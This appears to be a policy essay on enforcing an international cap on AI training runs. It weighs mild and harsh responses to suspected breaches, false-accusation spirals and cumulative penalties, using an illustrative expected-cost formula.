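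A laboratory could disperse its chips as North Vietnam dispersed its fuel, spreading them among smaller buildings or moving them underground. Its government could stockpile chips before an embargo. Engineers could learn to train one model across many sites, although slow connections between the sites would make training less efficient.

The finished model is hard to take back because its owners can copy its weights, a very large file of numbers, in hours and hide them almost anywhere. Destroying the data centre afterwards would delay the next model but leave this one intact. Iklé's restorative response would then mostly mean letting the injured country exceed the cap as well. That may restore the military balance, but it defeats the purpose of the agreement if both countries signed because they feared large models in general.

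Chips are easier to deny to a rival because advanced factories take years to build. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it could buy with a licence, while it tried to develop its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. He was defending his government's policy, though, and low orders could also mean China was preparing to do without American chips. If it succeeded, it would have less to fear from an embargo.

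Washington has also used much of this penalty already. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Part of the punishment for breaking any agreement would thus be in place before China entered it, just as Iran was under American sanctions before it broke the limits of its deal. Washington could offer to relax the restrictions in return for compliance, but it also values them as a way to protect the American lead in AI, which Bessent said American laboratories had to keep.

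An honest company might also use the time between steps to correct its accounts or stop a run that had exceeded the cap by mistake. But a cheat could use the same time to copy the model's weights, so a pause for explanations is safer if inspectors can first secure the records and the machines.

### What a mild first response would signal

A rival that is politely asked about a 10 percent excess learns that the other side can detect one. That alone could deter the next step if the rival had counted on going unnoticed. Being detected would be less of a deterrent to a government that did not care who knew, and Iran's enrichment showed how little repeated complaints achieve against such a government.

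The rival would also want to know what comes next. Kennedy's mild first steps in Cuba led quickly to more pressure, whereas NATO's early strikes in Bosnia were not followed by more. A question about a training run would look stronger if the inspection team was ready to travel and the next penalty was already law, and weak if the government needed six months to agree on the wording.

Officials on the other side would probably learn at least as much from politics. Chinese officials could point to Trump's remarks in September and his rejection of global regulation in November as evidence that he would not sacrifice much to enforce a cap. Americans could ask whether Xi's calls for cooperation on safety were partly meant to slow the country in the lead. Either government might also suspect that its rival complained mildly because it was close to the cap itself and wanted the same latitude. These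 doubts would exist whether the first response was mild or harsh.

A harsh first response can also send the wrong signal. If the United States cut off all chip sales over an apparent breach that might be a measurement error, China could reasonably conclude that Washington had been looking for an excuse. It would then have less reason to believe that complying would restore the sales.

### How a false accusation could start a spiral

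Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a model at 95 percent of the cap. The laboratory's software is unusually good, and the model is so capable that American analysts estimate the run at 130 percent. Washington demands an inspection within days. Beijing refuses because the inspectors might learn how the model works or what the army uses it for. American officials take the refusal as evidence of guilt and restrict chip sales again.

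Chinese officials know they kept to the cap, so they conclude that Washington will punish them whatever they do. They move some chips to undeclared sites to protect them from sabotage. The US learns of one of these sites from satellite images or an informant. There is now a real breach, and the American analysts think they were right all along. This is Jervis's spiral, and it could just as easily begin with a Chinese accusation against an American company.

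Covert sabotage would make the problem worse because large training runs often fail. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest model, nearly eight a day, and traced about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. A laboratory that feared sabotage could find suspicious faults in almost any week. If its rival was sabotaging it, neither government could prove afterwards which failures were accidents.

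The incident channel agreed in September might help a government explain an unusual run or ask about an apparent attack. But officials would have to decide beforehand what information to send and how soon the other side would answer. An alert with no agreed reply could frighten people without settling anything.

### When a harsh response is worth the risk

The right response depends partly on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let S be the cost of responding harshly to an innocent party, including any spiral that follows. Let L be the loss from leaving a real breach unanswered. If p is the probability that the breach is real, a harsh response has an expected cost of (1 − p) × S, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. A harsh response is the better choice when

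p > S / (S + L)

The numbers in this example are invented. With S at 30 and L at 10, the bar is 30 / (30 + 10), or 0.75. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 0.2 chance that its rival has broken the cap, which means odds of 1 to 4. It then receives a signal, such as a jump in a data centre's electricity use, that is four times as likely if there has been a breach as if there has not. The odds become 4 to 4, a probability of 0.5. A second, independent signal of the same strength makes the odds 16 to 4, a probability of 0.8. The government should wait after the first signal and respond harshly after the second, because only then is the probability above the bar.

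If L is 45 instead, the bar falls to 30 divided by 75, or 0.4. One signal, which gives 0.5, is now enough. A government can therefore be right to act on weaker evidence when a breach is more dangerous, even though it will accuse innocent parties more often.

The signals have to be independent for this to work. An estimate from electricity use and another from the size of the cooling plant may both depend on the same guess about how many chips are in the building. If the government already knows about the first signal, and the second is only 1.5 times as likely with a breach as without one, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6. That is below 0.75, although a briefing could truthfully present the two estimates as separate pieces of evidence.

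The example also assumes that a harsh response stops the breach and has no other downside when the target is guilty. Trade restrictions might fail to stop the breach and might have other downsides, and bombing a guilty nuclear power could be as dangerous as bombing an innocent one.

People who disagree about enforcement often seem to assign very different values to S and L. Anyone who shares MIRI's fear of extinction will set L very high. If L is 3,000 and S is still 30, the bar is about 0.01, and the government should act harshly before it has received any signal. Someone who thinks a strike would probably lead to nuclear war might set S at 3,000 and L at 45, which puts the bar above 0.98. Better inspections can change p, but they won't settle this disagreement. If both losses are enormous, the formula mostly shows how much a government would gain from learning the truth before it has to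 choose.

### Mild and slow responses

A mild response is justified at a lower probability of a breach because it does less harm to an innocent party. Suppose that an urgent inspection does 1 unit of harm to an innocent party, in lost time and exposed secrets, and averts 2 units of loss if the breach is real. The government should ask for an inspection when p is above 1/3. After the first signal p is 0.5, so it should ask at once, but a harsh response would still be a mistake. After the second signal, the harsh response is slightly better, with an expected benefit of 2 units against 1.4 for the inspection.

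The inspection can also supply that second signal, so these figures understate its value. If the inspectors find nothing, the government has avoided punishing an innocent rival. If the rival refuses to let them in, that is some evidence of a breach, though weaker when honest governments also have secrets to protect.

A slow response is worse than it appears, because the harm that a government can still prevent shrinks as the run continues. Suppose it waits until half of the 10 units of harm can no longer be prevented. L is then 5, and the bar for a harsh response is 30 divided by 35, or about 0.86. The two signals, at 0.8, would have justified action earlier but no longer do. Waiting can also bring better evidence, but a government that has one signal and does nothing with it gains neither evidence nor time.

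A government can choose how harshly to respond separately from how quickly, though critics of gradualism have often treated the two choices as one. Johnson, for example, could have kept his first two raids small without leaving twelve days between them.

### Counting breaches together

A government that judges each breach separately may never respond to any of them. If each of five breaches threatens a loss of 9 units, the bar for punishing one of them is 30 divided by 39, or 0.77. If the government treats them as a single campaign that threatens a loss of 45 units, the bar falls to 30 divided by 75, or 0.4. The rival therefore has an incentive to present the breaches as unrelated accidents.

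The total should include only harm that a response can still prevent or reverse. Punishing the fifth breach will not undo what the rival gained from the first four unless the rival also has to delete the models it built in those breaches or give up some chips. But the earlier breaches may help predict what the rival will do next, and each larger model may make the next one easier to build.

Weak evidence of cheating can also add up. Suppose that ten runs in a row look slightly too large, and that each result is only 1.3 times as likely if the rival is cheating as if it is not. If the results are independent, together they multiply the odds of cheating by about 13.8, which raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.78. No single result would have justified even an inspection. The calculation fails if the analysts made the same wrong assumption about the rival's software each time, because they would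 have repeated one error ten times. Inspecting one run could test that assumption and help correct the other nine estimates.

An agreement could count breaches cumulatively. Each country might have a yearly allowance for small errors, and any excess in one run would reduce what it could use in the next. The two sides would not have to agree about anyone's motives, because an honest mistake would have little effect, while a laboratory that went over by 10 percent every time would soon exhaust its allowance.

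### Deadlines and steps announced in advance

A deadline prevents a rival from prolonging the discussion until the model is finished. It also counters the accuser's own reluctance to decide, which was part of the trouble with Johnson's week-by-week choices. Deadlines are probably safest when used to get information. If a government has a fixed number of days to explain a training run and admit inspectors, missing the date leads to the next mild step, such as halting the run while the dispute continues.

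A deadline for an attack is much riskier, as the failed ultimatums to Japan and Iraq suggest. In the example, a government might reach the deadline with a probability of 0.5, below the bar of 0.75. An automatic strike would then be wrong, even if the deadline had helped speed up the talks.

Announcing the whole sequence in advance could make a mild first step look more resolute. NATO decided beforehand what would trigger bombing in Bosnia, and the two countries might similarly agree that an unexplained excess would lead first to an inspection, then to a halt in training and the loss of imported chips. A rival would then expect harsher steps to follow the inspection, while an innocent country would not mistake it for the start of a war.

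The disadvantage of a public schedule of penalties is that the rival can work out the penalty for each breach and prepare for the next one. It might decide that a larger model was worth a year without foreign chips. Cumulative penalties would make this harder, and the countries could specify the early measures but leave the most severe ones open. Their threats would then be less clear at the most severe stage, where a mistake would be most dangerous, but any government might find it difficult to sign a detailed public schedule of attacks on a nuclear power's data centres, and even harder to carry it out.
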